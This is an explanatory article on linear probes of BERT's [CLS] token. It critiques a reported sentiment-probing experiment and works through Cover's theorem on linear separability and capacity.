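# Linear probing of a transformer's [CLS] token and what linear separability shows

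## What is the [CLS] token, and what does a linear probe on it test?

A transformer is a type of neural network that turns a text or an image into a set of vectors, one for each piece (token) of the input. Many tasks need a single vector for the whole input. Deciding whether a film review is favourable, for example, requires one answer for the whole review. Some transformers therefore add an extra token to every input, called [CLS] (short for "classification"), whose vector comes to summarise the others. A single vector that represents the whole input is called a pooled representation. Averaging all the token vectors, with either equal or learned weights, also produces one.

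To find out what a [CLS] vector contains, researchers often fit a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input from the vector alone. Such a probe can classify every example correctly. *Attention Layers Provably Solve Single-Location Regression* (Marion, Biau and colleagues, 2024) reports this result for the language model BERT on synthetic sentences about sentiment, and concludes that the model builds a linear representation of the input inside the [CLS] token. Whether that conclusion follows depends on how the token gets its contents and on what a probe measures.

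### Tokens, vectors and attention

A language transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT, which Google researchers published in 2018, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Each has its own vector of d numbers, learned in training; in the smaller of the two main versions of BERT, d is 768. The model adds a second vector that depends on the token's position, because word order would otherwise have no effect on the later steps. BERT adds a third that marks whether the token belongs to the first or second of two text passages. The sum of these three vectors is the token's vector at layer 0.

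The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smaller BERT. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design. Each layer applies attention, then a small feed-forward network that processes each token's vector separately. In attention, the layer computes three shorter vectors from each token's vector, called the query, key and value. To update token i, it takes the dot product of i's query with the key of every token j, divides by the square root of the number of entries in the key, and converts the results into positive weights α that sum to one. It then computes the weighted sum of the values, α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …, passes it through another linear map, and adds the result to token i's existing vector. Several of these attention operations ("heads") run in parallel with different learned weights.

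Attention is therefore the only way information moves between tokens. The feed-forward network can transform the information already in a token's vector, but it cannot add information from the rest of the text.

At layer 0, the [CLS] token's vector is the sum of its token, position and passage vectors. These are the same for every input (the token always comes first), so the sum is too. A classifier that sees only this vector must give the same answer every time, so it scores 50% on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, as Marion and colleagues report. From layer 1 onwards, the vector differs between inputs, and all of those differences come from attention.

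The [CLS] token can gather information from the text while in first position only because BERT's attention runs in both directions. In GPT-style models, each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so the first token would receive no information from the rest of the text.

### What BERT's training asked of the token

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained their model on two tasks, using about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. In the first task, the training program picks 15% of the tokens at random and hides most of them, and the model has to predict the originals. It predicts each one from the final vector at that token's position, so this task doesn't directly train the final [CLS] vector.

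BERT's other pretraining task, next-sentence prediction, trains the [CLS] vector directly. The model receives two passages and uses the final [CLS] vector to decide whether the second followed the first in the source text. Half the time it did, and otherwise the second is a random passage from the corpus. The model is right 97 to 98% of the time. Pretraining therefore directly trained the vector for this yes-or-no decision and not for sentiment, although a vector that helps to match passages could well carry information about their topic or tone. Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that the vector is not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning.

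Fine-tuning means further training on labelled examples of a particular task. The user puts a new classification layer on top of the [CLS] vector and trains it together with all of the model's weights (110 million in the smaller BERT), so the vector can change to suit the task. A frozen model keeps its weights while someone fits a classifier to its vectors, which makes it the right model for testing what pretraining left in the [CLS] token. A probe on the last layer of frozen BERT therefore uses the same vector that the footnote warns about.

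*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted the [CLS] token from text to images. Its Vision Transformer cuts an image into small square patches, treats each patch as a token, and puts a learned class vector in front, following BERT. The model learned mainly from labelled images, and the classifier took the class vector as its direct input. If a probe finds the training categories in that vector, it finds what training was designed to put there, whereas sentiment in BERT's [CLS] token has no such obvious explanation.

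### The linear probe

Write h for the vector under study, with its d numbers. A linear probe has d weights w₁, …, w_d and one further number b, the bias. It computes the score

w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

and predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. In short, the prediction is sign(w·h + b). On a BERT vector this gives the probe 769 adjustable numbers.

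w and b are usually chosen by logistic regression, which converts each score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and finds the values that make the true labels of the training examples most probable. With more than two classes, the probe computes one score per class. For example, in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) fit probes to predict the subject, verb or object of sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", where the subject is one of 77 occupations.

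The fitting problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck in a false minimum. But if some w and b classify every training example correctly, scaling both up always makes every true label more probable, so the search never settles on final values. Standard software makes it settle by penalising large weights, though the penalised fit may misclassify a few examples even when a perfect solution exists. A probe that gets every training example right therefore shows that a perfect solution exists, but one may also exist when the probe gets only 99% right.

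The term "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compared probes to thermometers because they take readings at many places in a model without disturbing it. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error on validation images fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block measured. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the practice to work from 2015 that predicted grammatical properties from word vectors. Google now runs probes on its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes.

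### Linear separability

The points where w·h + b = 0 form a line if h has two coordinates, a plane if it has three, and a hyperplane in general. Two classes of points are linearly separable when some hyperplane has all of one class on one side and all of the other on the opposite side.

A square has corners at (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). If only (1,1) is positive, a line can separate the classes. With w = (1,1) and b = −1.5, the scores are −1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. If instead (0,0) and (1,1) are positive and the other two corners are negative, no line can separate the classes. The positive corners require b > 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. The negative corners require w₁ + b < 0 and w₂ + b < 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, a contradiction.

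Adding a third coordinate, the product of the first two, makes the second labelling linearly separable. The point (1,1) becomes (1,1,1), and the others get a zero. Then w = (−1, −1, 2) with b = 0.5 gives the positive points a score of 0.5 and the negative points −0.5. The third coordinate adds no information, because anyone could compute it from the first two, but it puts the existing information into a form that a linear classifier can use.

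Alain and Bengio illustrate the same distinction with a picture of a lion. The raw bytes of the image file contain all the information in the picture, but a person looking at them would not recognise the lion in time to run. In an ordinary layered network, a later layer cannot contain more information about the input than the layer before it. Probes still do better on later layers because the network has rearranged the information. The limit on information applies to a layer as a whole, but the [CLS] position on its own starts with no information about the input and gains it from other positions through attention. A successful probe on [CLS] therefore shows that attention has brought the information to that position and that the information is linearly readable there.

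### Three claims about a successful probe

When people say that a probe "works", they may mean that the training examples are separable, that the probe classifies new examples well, or that the model uses the information.

Linear separability is a geometric property of a finite set of points. Perfect training accuracy proves that the training points are separable, but it doesn't show that the probe will classify other points correctly. A probe with enough weights can separate the training examples by using chance patterns in the sample.

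To show that a probe classifies new examples well, researchers need to test it on examples that were not used to fit it. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) shows a standard way to do this. The study splits 1,128 prompts, at six levels of difficulty, into six parts and fits the probe six times, each time leaving out a different part for testing, so each prompt is classified once by a probe fitted without it. Performance also depends on how the new examples differ from those used for fitting. Kramár and colleagues found that probes they had trained on short prompts failed on long ones. The training examples don't have to be linearly separable, since a probe that gets 95% of them right may do just as well on new ones.

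Fitting a probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Belinkov points out that the model and the probe are trained separately, so the probe's accuracy shows a correlation between vectors and labels, but not whether the property plays any part in the model's predictions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey of interpretability research, where they say that a probe shows that information is decodable. To show that the model uses it, a researcher has to change the vector and see whether the output changes. The study of prompt difficulty takes a probe's success at a layer to mean that later parts of the network can access the signal, which is reasonable, but they may not use it.

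A filter for dangerous requests, for example, only has to classify new requests correctly, so it doesn't matter whether the model itself relies on the same direction in its vectors. A claim about how the model works also needs evidence that the model relies on that direction.

### Why a linear classifier?

A neural network with a hidden layer would often predict the label better than a linear probe, but it might do the computation itself. For example, a classifier that can multiply coordinates can solve the second labelling of the square's four corners without any help from the representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019) state in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation loses nothing of the input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough data can learn any task from it. We would then learn little about the model from the probe's success.

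Another reason to use a linear probe is that parts of the model are linear too. Attention computes its queries, keys and values with linear maps, and BERT's users add a linear classification layer for fine-tuning. If a linear probe can read some information, these parts could pick it up in a single step.

A failed linear probe proves little. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) describes a case from a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. When researchers instead probed for whether the stone belonged to the player or the opponent, accuracy rose to 99% at one of the middle layers. The vectors did encode the board, but in terms of player and opponent rather than black and white. Relabelling doesn't work for every property. Some language models,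 for example, place the days of the week on a circle. For these reasons, some researchers argue for using the most flexible probe available, which is sensible for testing whether the information is there at all, but not for testing whether it is there in linear form.

A linear probe can still memorise its labels. Hewitt and Liang compared a linear probe with a small neural network on vectors from ELMo, a language model that predates BERT. The two were almost equally accurate at naming each word's part of speech, with the linear probe at 97.2% and the neural network at 97.3%. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising which word had which tag. The neural network scored 92.8% on this task and the linear probe 71.2%. The linear probe is clearly more trustworthy, but it still got most of the random tags right.

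## What did a linear probe find in BERT's [CLS] token?

Marion and colleagues presented their mostly mathematical paper at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. They analyse a simplified attention layer on a task where a single token determines the answer and that token's position varies between inputs. The BERT experiment motivates the theory by showing that a language task can have this form and that a linear classifier can predict the answer from a real transformer's [CLS] vector.

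The paper opens with an example adapted from song lyrics. A question about the singer's feelings is followed by the answer "I'm feeling good" or "I'm feeling awful", and the task is to classify the sentiment of the second sentence only. Changing one word flips the correct label. The experiment itself used much plainer sentences generated from templates, so the researchers knew exactly which word set each label.

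### The training sentences

The training set uses two templates:

- **Template A:** The city is [sentiment adjective]. [Pronoun] [colour adjective] [animal] is [adverb] [sentiment adjective].
- **Template B:** The city is [sentiment adjective]. [Pronoun] [sentiment adjective] [animal] is [adverb] [colour adjective].

Each bracket is a slot filled from a short, hand-picked list of words. The sentiment adjectives include "nice" and "dirty". With ordinary words in the other slots, template A could produce "The city is dirty. My brown dog is very nice." Template B swaps the colour and sentiment adjectives in the second sentence, giving "The city is dirty. My nice dog is very brown."

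The label depends only on the sentiment adjective in the second sentence. "Nice" gives +1 and "dirty" gives −1, so both examples above are positive, and the remark about the city is a distraction. (In describing the labels, the authors list "delightful" as both a positive and a negative word. This must be a slip in the text, because identical sentences with opposite labels would make a perfect score impossible.)

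The training set contains every possible combination of the words in the templates' slots, so even short word lists produce thousands of sentences. Each template has six slots. If these had 6, 6, 6, 6, 3 and 2 options, for example, one template would yield 7,776 sentences and two would yield 15,552, the size of the actual training set. Some slots can be left empty, so the sentences vary in length. Half of the examples are positive and half are negative, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

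This design rules out several shortcuts. Each adjective for the city occurs equally often with both labels, so it doesn't predict the label. A rule based only on the last word fails on template B, where the last word is a colour. Word counts aren't enough either, because "The city is dirty. My brown dog is very nice" and "The city is nice. My brown dog is very dirty" contain exactly the same words but have opposite labels. To classify both correctly, a probe needs a vector that reflects which adjective belongs to which sentence.

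### The test sentences

The four test sets also have equal numbers of positive and negative examples. The baseline test keeps the two templates and the sentiment adjectives from training but changes other words, such as the animals and adverbs. No sentence appears in both the training set and the baseline test.

Another test uses sentiment adjectives that are absent from the training set. This is much harder because the adjective alone determines the label, and the probe was not trained on any sentence containing it. The probe can succeed only if BERT's [CLS] vectors for sentences with the new adjectives resemble those for sentences with adjectives of the same sentiment from the training set, at least along the direction the probe uses.

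Another test uses the familiar adjectives in a new pattern: "Hello, how are you? Good evening, [pronoun] [colour adjective] [animal] is [adverb] [sentiment adjective]." The last test combines this pattern with unseen adjectives.

### The model and the probes

The model is a frozen bert-base-uncased, the smaller version of BERT in a variant that lowercases all text. The paper describes its pretraining as predicting hidden words and doesn't mention next-sentence prediction, the task Devlin and colleagues used to train the [CLS] vector directly.

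Marion and colleagues took each sentence's [CLS] vector at layer 0 and after each of the 12 layers. They fitted a separate logistic regression at each of these 13 points, using only that point's [CLS] vectors and the labels of the 15,552 training sentences.

The published text gives some test scores as a range, but Marion and colleagues charted each test's score in the 2024 version of the paper. All scores in this table are averages over layers 1 to 12.

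| Sentences | Change from training | Number of sentences | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | None | 15,552 | 100% |
| Baseline test | Other animals, adverbs and so on | 4,608 | 95% |
| Unseen adjectives | New sentiment adjectives | 3,072 | 64% |
| New pattern | Different sentence pattern | 144 | 75% |
| New pattern and unseen adjectives | Both | 96 | 69% |

### Chance at layer 0, perfection from layer 1

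At layer 0, the probe scored 50% because its training set there was 15,552 copies of one point, half with each label. It would score 50% with any balanced labels and any model weights, so this result is not evidence of what BERT learned.

From layer 1 onwards, the average training accuracy is 100%, so all 12 probes classified every training sentence correctly, with no errors in 186,624 classifications. A single error would give an average of 99.9995%, which also rounds to 100%, but the authors call the accuracy perfect and state that the data are linearly separable. They fitted the probes with scikit-learn, a software library that penalises large weights by default. If they kept that default, the probes reached 100% despite the penalty.

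The training examples are therefore linearly separable after the first layer. Attention in that layer uses the other tokens' layer-0 vectors, so the vector for "nice" does not yet contain any information about the words around it, such as whether they describe a dog or a city. After just one round of attention and the feed-forward network, a linear probe can recover every training label from the [CLS] vector.

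A perfect score at every layer also hides any differences between the layers. *Metric Learning Encoding Models Identify Processing Profiles* (2025) reports a similar pattern for grammatical features in BERT, with linear classifiers almost perfect for every feature at all 12 layers. The researchers also fitted a model that relates the features to BERT's vectors, and measured each feature's importance by how much worse the model did on held-out data when they shuffled that feature's values. One feature was whether a clause sits in the middle of the sentence, as in "the boy that the girl sees runs", or at the end. Its importance was negligible in the early layers and rose more than a thousandfold at layer 5. The linear classifiers' accuracy didn't reflect this change because it was already close to 100%.

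### What the test scores add

In the baseline test, the probes misclassified 5% of the sentences, or about 230 of the 4,608 at a typical layer. The sentiment adjectives and templates were the same as in training, so these errors come from changes to words that don't affect the label. The hyperplanes separated the training set perfectly, but they were partly fitted to its particular animals and adverbs. Still, 95% accuracy is far above chance, and most of what the probes learned carried over to new sentences.

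Accuracy fell to 64% with unseen adjectives, which is better than chance but closer to chance than to a perfect score. This average may hide large differences between layers. For example, six layers at 50% and six at 78% would also average 64%. The paper doesn't report scores for each layer, so it isn't clear whether sentiment carries over to new words weakly throughout the model or fairly well in part of it.

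With familiar adjectives in the new pattern, accuracy was 75%, 20 points lower than in the baseline test, possibly because the deciding word moves. If every word is one token and [CLS] is at position 0, "nice" is at position 11 in "The city is dirty. My brown dog is very nice." In the new pattern, "nice" is at position 15 in the same remark about the dog. BERT adds a different vector for each position, so a probe that partly relies on where the adjective was in training could misclassify the new text.

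Oddly, the probes did better when the authors changed both the adjectives and the pattern (69%) than when they changed only the adjectives (64%). The new pattern may be easier in one respect, because it has no remark about a city to compete with the deciding adjective. The difference could also be chance. With only 96 test sentences, the standard error of one probe's accuracy would be almost five percentage points even if the sentences were independent, which they aren't fully, because they share many words.

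### How the authors reason from the result

The probe's perfect training score shows that the 15,552 [CLS] vectors are linearly separable at every layer from 1 to 12.

They then compare the number of examples with the number of dimensions, and there are about 20 times as many sentences as numbers in each vector. A perfect probe must give every training sentence a score with the right sign, so it has to satisfy 15,552 conditions with only 769 adjustable numbers. They call it "far from trivial" that this is possible. Thomas Cover's 1965 theorem gives the exact odds that a perfect probe exists when the labels are random, under a condition on how the points are arranged.

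Because the numbers alone did not make separability likely, the authors attribute it to the model. They write that it "demonstrates" that BERT constructs a linear representation of the input inside the [CLS] token. Elsewhere they describe the finding more modestly, as an internal representation sufficient to solve the task with a linear classifier. The second wording is closer to what the experiment tested, which was a single yes-or-no property of the input.

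The authors take the 95% score on the baseline test as a sign of some ability to generalise. They infer from the scores of 64 to 75% on the other tests that the representation is "to some extent universal", meaning that it partly survives changes in wording and sentence structure.

### Comparisons the authors did not report

The only comparison in the experiment is with layer 0, where no probe could have done better than chance. The paper reports no results for an untrained model, which would have the same layers as BERT but random weights. Attention in such a model also carries information from the other tokens to [CLS], so the [CLS] vectors would differ between sentences too. Fitting the same probes to them would show how much of the separability depends on training.

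They also report no test with arbitrary labels. Such a test would keep BERT's vectors but replace the sentiment labels with meaningless ones, for example by assigning each sentence to a class at random. A researcher could instead assign each adjective to a random class, so that "nice" and "dirty" might end up together. Hewitt and Liang did this with random word tags, and they call this kind of task a control task. If the probe also separated the arbitrary classes, its perfect score on sentiment would be less informative about sentiment in particular.

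There is also no baseline that uses the words without BERT. The simplest would fit logistic regression to word counts. It could not reach 100% on the training set, which includes pairs of sentences that contain the same words but have opposite labels. A version that counted the words of the two sentences separately could classify every training sentence correctly just by giving positive weights to the favourable adjectives in the second sentence and negative weights to the unfavourable ones.

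These comparisons would need little computing. Each of the paper's experiments took less than an hour on an ordinary laptop, and testing an untrained BERT or a new set of labels would take about as long.

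## Why is perfect separation surprising when examples outnumber dimensions?

Marion and colleagues base their argument on the fact that there are 15,552 training sentences and only 768 numbers in each vector. However, having more examples than dimensions doesn't by itself make a perfect score surprising. If someone labelled 1,000 sentences by coin toss, a linear probe on vectors of this length would normally still separate the two classes. With 15,552 sentences, the chance of perfect separation would be about 2 × 10^−3355.

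Both statements follow from Cover's 1965 theorem, which counts how many labellings of a set of points a hyperplane can produce. Cover had proved it a year earlier in a report for the US Air Force, *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964).

### Cover's count

A labelling assigns each of N points to one of two classes, so N points have 2^N labellings. Cover's theorem gives the number of these that are linearly separable.

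The simplest probes have no bias. They predict sign(w·x), so their hyperplanes all pass through the origin. Adding a bias is equivalent to adding one dimension, because if every vector x is replaced by (1, x), the bias becomes the weight on the 1. A probe with a bias on BERT's 768 numbers is therefore equivalent to a probe without a bias on 769.

The theorem also applies only to points in general position. In d dimensions, this means that any d or fewer of the points are linearly independent (Orhan, 2014, *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*). For points in the plane and a probe with a bias, it means that no three points lie on one line.

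The number of separable labellings is then

C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)]

where (n choose k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n, and is zero if k is larger than n.

For four points in the plane and a probe with a bias, N = 4 and d = 3, so the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 separable labellings out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the two inseparable labellings are the earlier example, with diagonally opposite corners in the same class, and its reverse. Computer scientists call this the XOR problem.

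The formula contains only N and d, so the exact positions of the points don't matter. If one of the four points moves inside the triangle formed by the other three, a line can now separate every split into two pairs, but it can't separate the inner point from the other three. That again gives two failures, so the total is still 14.

### Why the formula holds

*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi, 2019) gives a short version of the proof, which adds one point at a time.

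Many hyperplanes produce the same separable labelling of N points. When a new point x is added, one of these hyperplanes may pass through it. If one does, tilting it slightly one way puts x on the positive side, and tilting it slightly the other way puts x on the negative side. A small enough tilt keeps all the old points on their original sides, so the old labelling leads to two separable labellings of the N + 1 points.

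If no hyperplane that produces the old labelling passes through x, the old labelling can be extended to x in only one way. Suppose instead that two weight vectors both produced the old labelling but put x on opposite sides. Changing one gradually into the other would keep every old point on its correct side, because each score along the way is a weighted average of two scores with the same sign. But the score of x would change sign, so at some moment it would be zero and the hyperplane would pass through x, which contradicts the assumption.

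So C(N+1, d) equals C(N, d) plus the number of old labellings that some hyperplane through x can produce. A hyperplane passes through x when w·x = 0, which leaves w only d − 1 dimensions to vary in. The scores of the old points then depend only on the parts of them that are perpendicular to x. The question has become how many labellings of N points are separable in d − 1 dimensions, and the answer is C(N, d−1). Therefore

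C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1).

A single point can go in either class, so C(1, d) = 2, and in zero dimensions there is no hyperplane, so C(N, 0) = 0. The closed formula gives these starting values. It also satisfies the recursion, because (N choose k) = (N−1 choose k) + (N−1 choose k−1), the rule that generates Pascal's triangle.

The first few values are:

| Points N | All labellings | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 |
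|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 2 | 8 | 14 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 2 | 10 | 22 | 30 |
| 6 | 64 | 2 | 12 | 32 | 52 |

From the second row on, each entry for d = 2 or more is the sum of the entry above it and the entry above and to the left.

The d = 2 column also has a simple geometric explanation. The possible weight vectors w form a plane, and each example x defines a line through its origin, w·x = 0, that separates the weights that classify x as positive from those that classify it as negative. N such lines cut the plane into 2N wedges, and all the weights in one wedge produce the same labelling. In higher dimensions, N hyperplanes through the origin cut the space into C(N, d) regions. In later work, Cover and the statistician Bradley Efron credit the two- and three-dimensional cases of this result to Steiner in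 1826 and the general case to Schläfli.

### Two points per dimension

Dividing C(N, d) by 2^N gives the chance that a random labelling is separable:

P = [(N−1 choose 0) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)] / 2^(N−1)

This is also the chance of getting fewer than d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin.

When N is at most d, there are at most d − 1 tosses, so there are always fewer than d heads, P is 1, and every labelling is separable. When N = 2d, there are 2d − 1 tosses, and getting fewer than d heads means getting more tails than heads. The number of tosses is odd, so there are no ties and P is exactly one half. In the table, 2 of 4, 8 of 16 and 32 of 64 labellings are separable at N = 2d. When N is much larger than 2d, d is far below the expected number of heads, so P is tiny.

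Cover also considered adding randomly labelled points one by one until no hyperplane can separate them. The largest number of points that are still separable follows the same distribution as the number of coin tosses needed to get d heads, which is 2d on average. He proposed 2d as the separating capacity of a linear classifier, or two points per adjustable weight. Koford and Brown had already found this value in experiments.

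For a probe on BERT vectors, d is 769 and the capacity is 1,538 points. The standard deviation of the breaking point is only about 39, so separability falls abruptly as points are added. A random labelling of 1,400 points is separable about 99.99% of the time, and a random labelling of 1,700 points only about 0.004% of the time. In low dimensions the fall is gradual. A line can still separate 23% of the possible labellings of eight points in the plane, where there are 2.7 points per adjustable number. At the same ratio with 769 adjustable numbers, the share is below 10^−29.

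*Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) distinguishes this separation capacity from the better-known Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that can be arranged so that every labelling is separable, which is 769 for this probe. Separation capacity is the largest number for which at least half of the labellings are separable in almost every arrangement. To test whether a perfect score could be luck, the number of examples should be compared with the capacity. A training set somewhat larger than the VC dimension doesn't rule out luck, because nearly all labellings of 1,000 points are still separable.

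Cover's count also applies to curved boundaries if the boundary's formula is linear in its adjustable numbers. A probe that used the coordinates of a BERT vector, their squares, and every product of two coordinates would have 296,065 adjustable numbers, which is more than the 15,552 training sentences. If the expanded vectors were in general position, this probe could fit any labelling of those sentences, so a perfect score would not be evidence of anything.

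### The calculation for BERT

The chance that random labels for the training sentences would be separable equals the chance of getting at most 768 heads in 15,551 fair coin tosses, which would produce about 7,776 heads on average.

The largest term in the sum is (15,551 choose 768), which is about 4.4 × 10^1326. Each of the other terms is roughly a twentieth of the one after it, so together they add about 5%, bringing the total to about 4.7 × 10^1326. Dividing by 2^15,551, which is about 2.1 × 10^4681, gives 2.2 × 10^−3355.

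The formula assumes that the vectors are in general position, and vectors from template sentences may well not be. But Häberle and Bölcskei prove that vectors not in general position never have more separable labellings than the formula gives, so the figure is an upper limit when the labels are set by independent coin tosses.

Exactly half of the sentences in the experiment were positive, so the labels were not quite like coin tosses, but this makes hardly any difference. About 1 in 156 random labellings of 15,552 points has classes of equal size. Even if every separable labelling were one of these, counting only balanced labellings would raise the chance of perfect separation by a factor of 156, to 3.5 × 10^−3353.

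### Unequal classes and the logistic regression threshold

Very unequal classes matter more, because a hyperplane can often separate a handful of positive examples from the rest even when their labels are arbitrary. Candès and Sur (2018) worked out how large this effect is in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, their study of when logistic regression has a best solution.

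Logistic regression's weights grow without limit when some hyperplane classifies every training example correctly, which statisticians call complete separation. They also do so in quasi-complete separation, where no example is on the wrong side of the hyperplane but some are exactly on it, so unlimited growth is not quite proof of perfect separation. For example, if the positive examples are at 0, 1 and 2 on a line and the negative examples are at 0, −1 and −2, no classifier can get both examples at 0 right. But a larger weight still makes the other four labels more probable and leaves the two at 0 unchanged. In every other case the classes overlap, and a finite best solution exists.

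Candès and Sur assume that the vectors come from a normal distribution and that the number of examples N and the number of dimensions d grow together in a fixed ratio. If the labels are random and balanced, the probability that the classes are separable approaches zero when d/N is below 1/2 and one when it is above 1/2. This threshold is the same as Cover's two points per dimension.

If 90% of the labels fall in one class, the threshold for d/N drops to 0.255, so random labels remain separable up to about 3.9 examples per dimension, almost twice as many as with balanced classes. The researchers checked the formula on simulated sets of 4,000 examples, with 50 sets per setting. With 90% of labels in one class, the classes overlapped in every set when d/N was below 0.24 and were separable in every set when it was above 0.28.

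For BERT's training set, d/N is about 0.05. According to the formula, random labels would be separable at this ratio only if just over 99% of them were in one class. A researcher who probes for a rare property, such as whether a text contains a request for help with a crime, could have classes this unbalanced, and random labels would then be separable even with 20 examples per dimension. Marion and colleagues used equal classes, so this does not apply to their result.

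The threshold also falls when the labels depend on the vectors, and the stronger the dependence, the further it falls. *Monotonicity of Linear Separability Under Translation* (Bruckstein and Cover, 1985) gives a related result for points assigned to two classes by coin toss. If all the points of one class are shifted in a fixed direction, moving them further can raise but never lower the chance that the classes are separable. Separability far beyond the capacity is therefore evidence of a relationship between vectors and labels, because such a relationship makes separation more likely, and without one separation is practically impossible.

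A perfect score doesn't show how far apart the classes are, though. The physicist Elizabeth Gardner extended the theory to classifiers that must keep every point at least a certain distance, called the margin, from the hyperplane. Chung (2017), in *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds*, gives Gardner's formula for random points whose coordinates have a standard deviation of 1. The capacity is two points per dimension with no margin and about 0.52 with a margin of 1. Separation with a wide margin is therefore stronger evidence than separation alone, but Marion and colleagues don't report the margins of their probes.

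### Testing for separability directly

When a probe scores below 100%, linear programming can determine whether the examples are separable. Linear programming means finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, usually while maximizing or minimizing some total, and standard software does this reliably.

Write yᵢ for the label of example i, +1 or −1. The examples are separable if there are weights w and a bias b such that

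yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every i.

The number 1 is arbitrary, since multiplying w and b by a constant scales all the scores. The BERT experiment gives a problem with 769 unknowns and 15,552 inequalities. The software either finds a solution or shows that none exists.

Candès and Sur use a slightly different program in their simulations. It maximises the sum of the terms yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b), keeping each term at zero or above and each weight between −1 and 1. Setting w and b to zero always satisfies these conditions and gives a total of zero. If a positive total is possible, the examples are completely or quasi-completely separated.

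When no hyperplane separates the two classes, some weighted average of the positive points equals some weighted average of the negative points. Finding two such averages proves that no separating hyperplane exists. In the XOR labelling of the square, for example, the positive pair and the negative pair have the same midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), and a separating line would need to have this point on both of its sides.

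Ordinary probe software can miss a separating hyperplane because it penalises large weights. Suppose 100 negative examples lie at 0 on a line and one positive example lies at 0.1. Any threshold between 0 and 0.1 separates them, but a classifier needs a large weight to distinguish such close points with confidence. If the software minimises the usual logistic loss plus half the square of the weight, the best solution has a weight of only about 0.1 and classifies all 101 examples as negative. Its total penalised loss is about 6, while the lowest for any solution that classifies every example correctly is about 60. The software therefore reports 99% accuracy on perfectly separable data.

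This doesn't affect the 100% scores from BERT, but it would matter for the comparisons that Marion and colleagues did not report. If a penalised probe scored 98% on arbitrary labels, for instance, those labels could still be linearly separable, and a linear program would show whether they were.

### What separation leaves open about new points

If one hyperplane separates the training examples, others usually do too, so two probes could both classify those examples perfectly and still disagree about a new point. Cover called a new point ambiguous if one separating hyperplane puts it in the positive class and another puts it in the negative class.

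The proof of the counting formula already contains the answer to how often this happens. A point is ambiguous exactly when some separating hyperplane can pass through it, and C(N, d−1) of the C(N, d) separable labellings allow this. If all the separable labellings are equally likely, the chance that a new point is ambiguous is

C(N, d−1) / C(N, d).

For four points in the plane, the chance that a new point is ambiguous is 8/14, or 57%. In high dimensions, the chance stays close to 1 until the number of points per dimension, β, reaches 2, and is about 1/(β − 1) beyond that. With three points per dimension, half of all new points are still ambiguous, even though random labels are almost never separable at that ratio. For the BERT experiment, β is 20.2 and the chance is 5.2%.

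The probes also misclassified 5% of the baseline test sentences, but this error rate is unrelated to the calculated share of ambiguous points. That share measures how tightly the training labels constrain the hyperplane, and calculating it doesn't involve the true labels of new points. The hyperplane the software chose may well classify an ambiguous point correctly, and it can misclassify an unambiguous one. If every label, including the new one, came from a coin toss, all the separating hyperplanes would agree on most new points and would misclassify about half of those.

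It also averages over all separable labellings, most of which are unrelated to sentiment. It doesn't depend on which new sentences the researchers choose, as long as the vectors remain in general position, so it would give the same 5.2% for sentences with unfamiliar adjectives, where the actual error rate was 36%.

### What the calculation rules out

The calculation treats random labelling as the hypothesis under test and shows that a perfect score would be almost impossible if it were true. Pattern-recognition researchers have complained that Cover's assumptions are unrealistic. 37steps' *curse of dimensionality*, a blog article, argues that real labels don't come from a process in which all labellings are equally probable, and that the theory is almost useless in practice. That is a fair objection to using the theorem to predict how well a classifier will do on a real task, but it doesn't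 apply to using the theorem to test whether the labels are random.

The hypothesis is narrow because it assumes that an independent coin toss decides each sentence's label, and labels can be arbitrary without being independent. Rotondo and colleagues studied pairs of points in which both members share a label decided by a coin toss. If the two members are nearly identical, the capacity is close to two pairs, or four points, per dimension, because classifying both members is hardly more difficult than classifying one. If they are at right angles, the capacity is one pair per dimension, the same two points as with independent labels. So when similar examples always share a label, they are easier to separate than the same number of independently labeled examples, even if the labels are meaningless.

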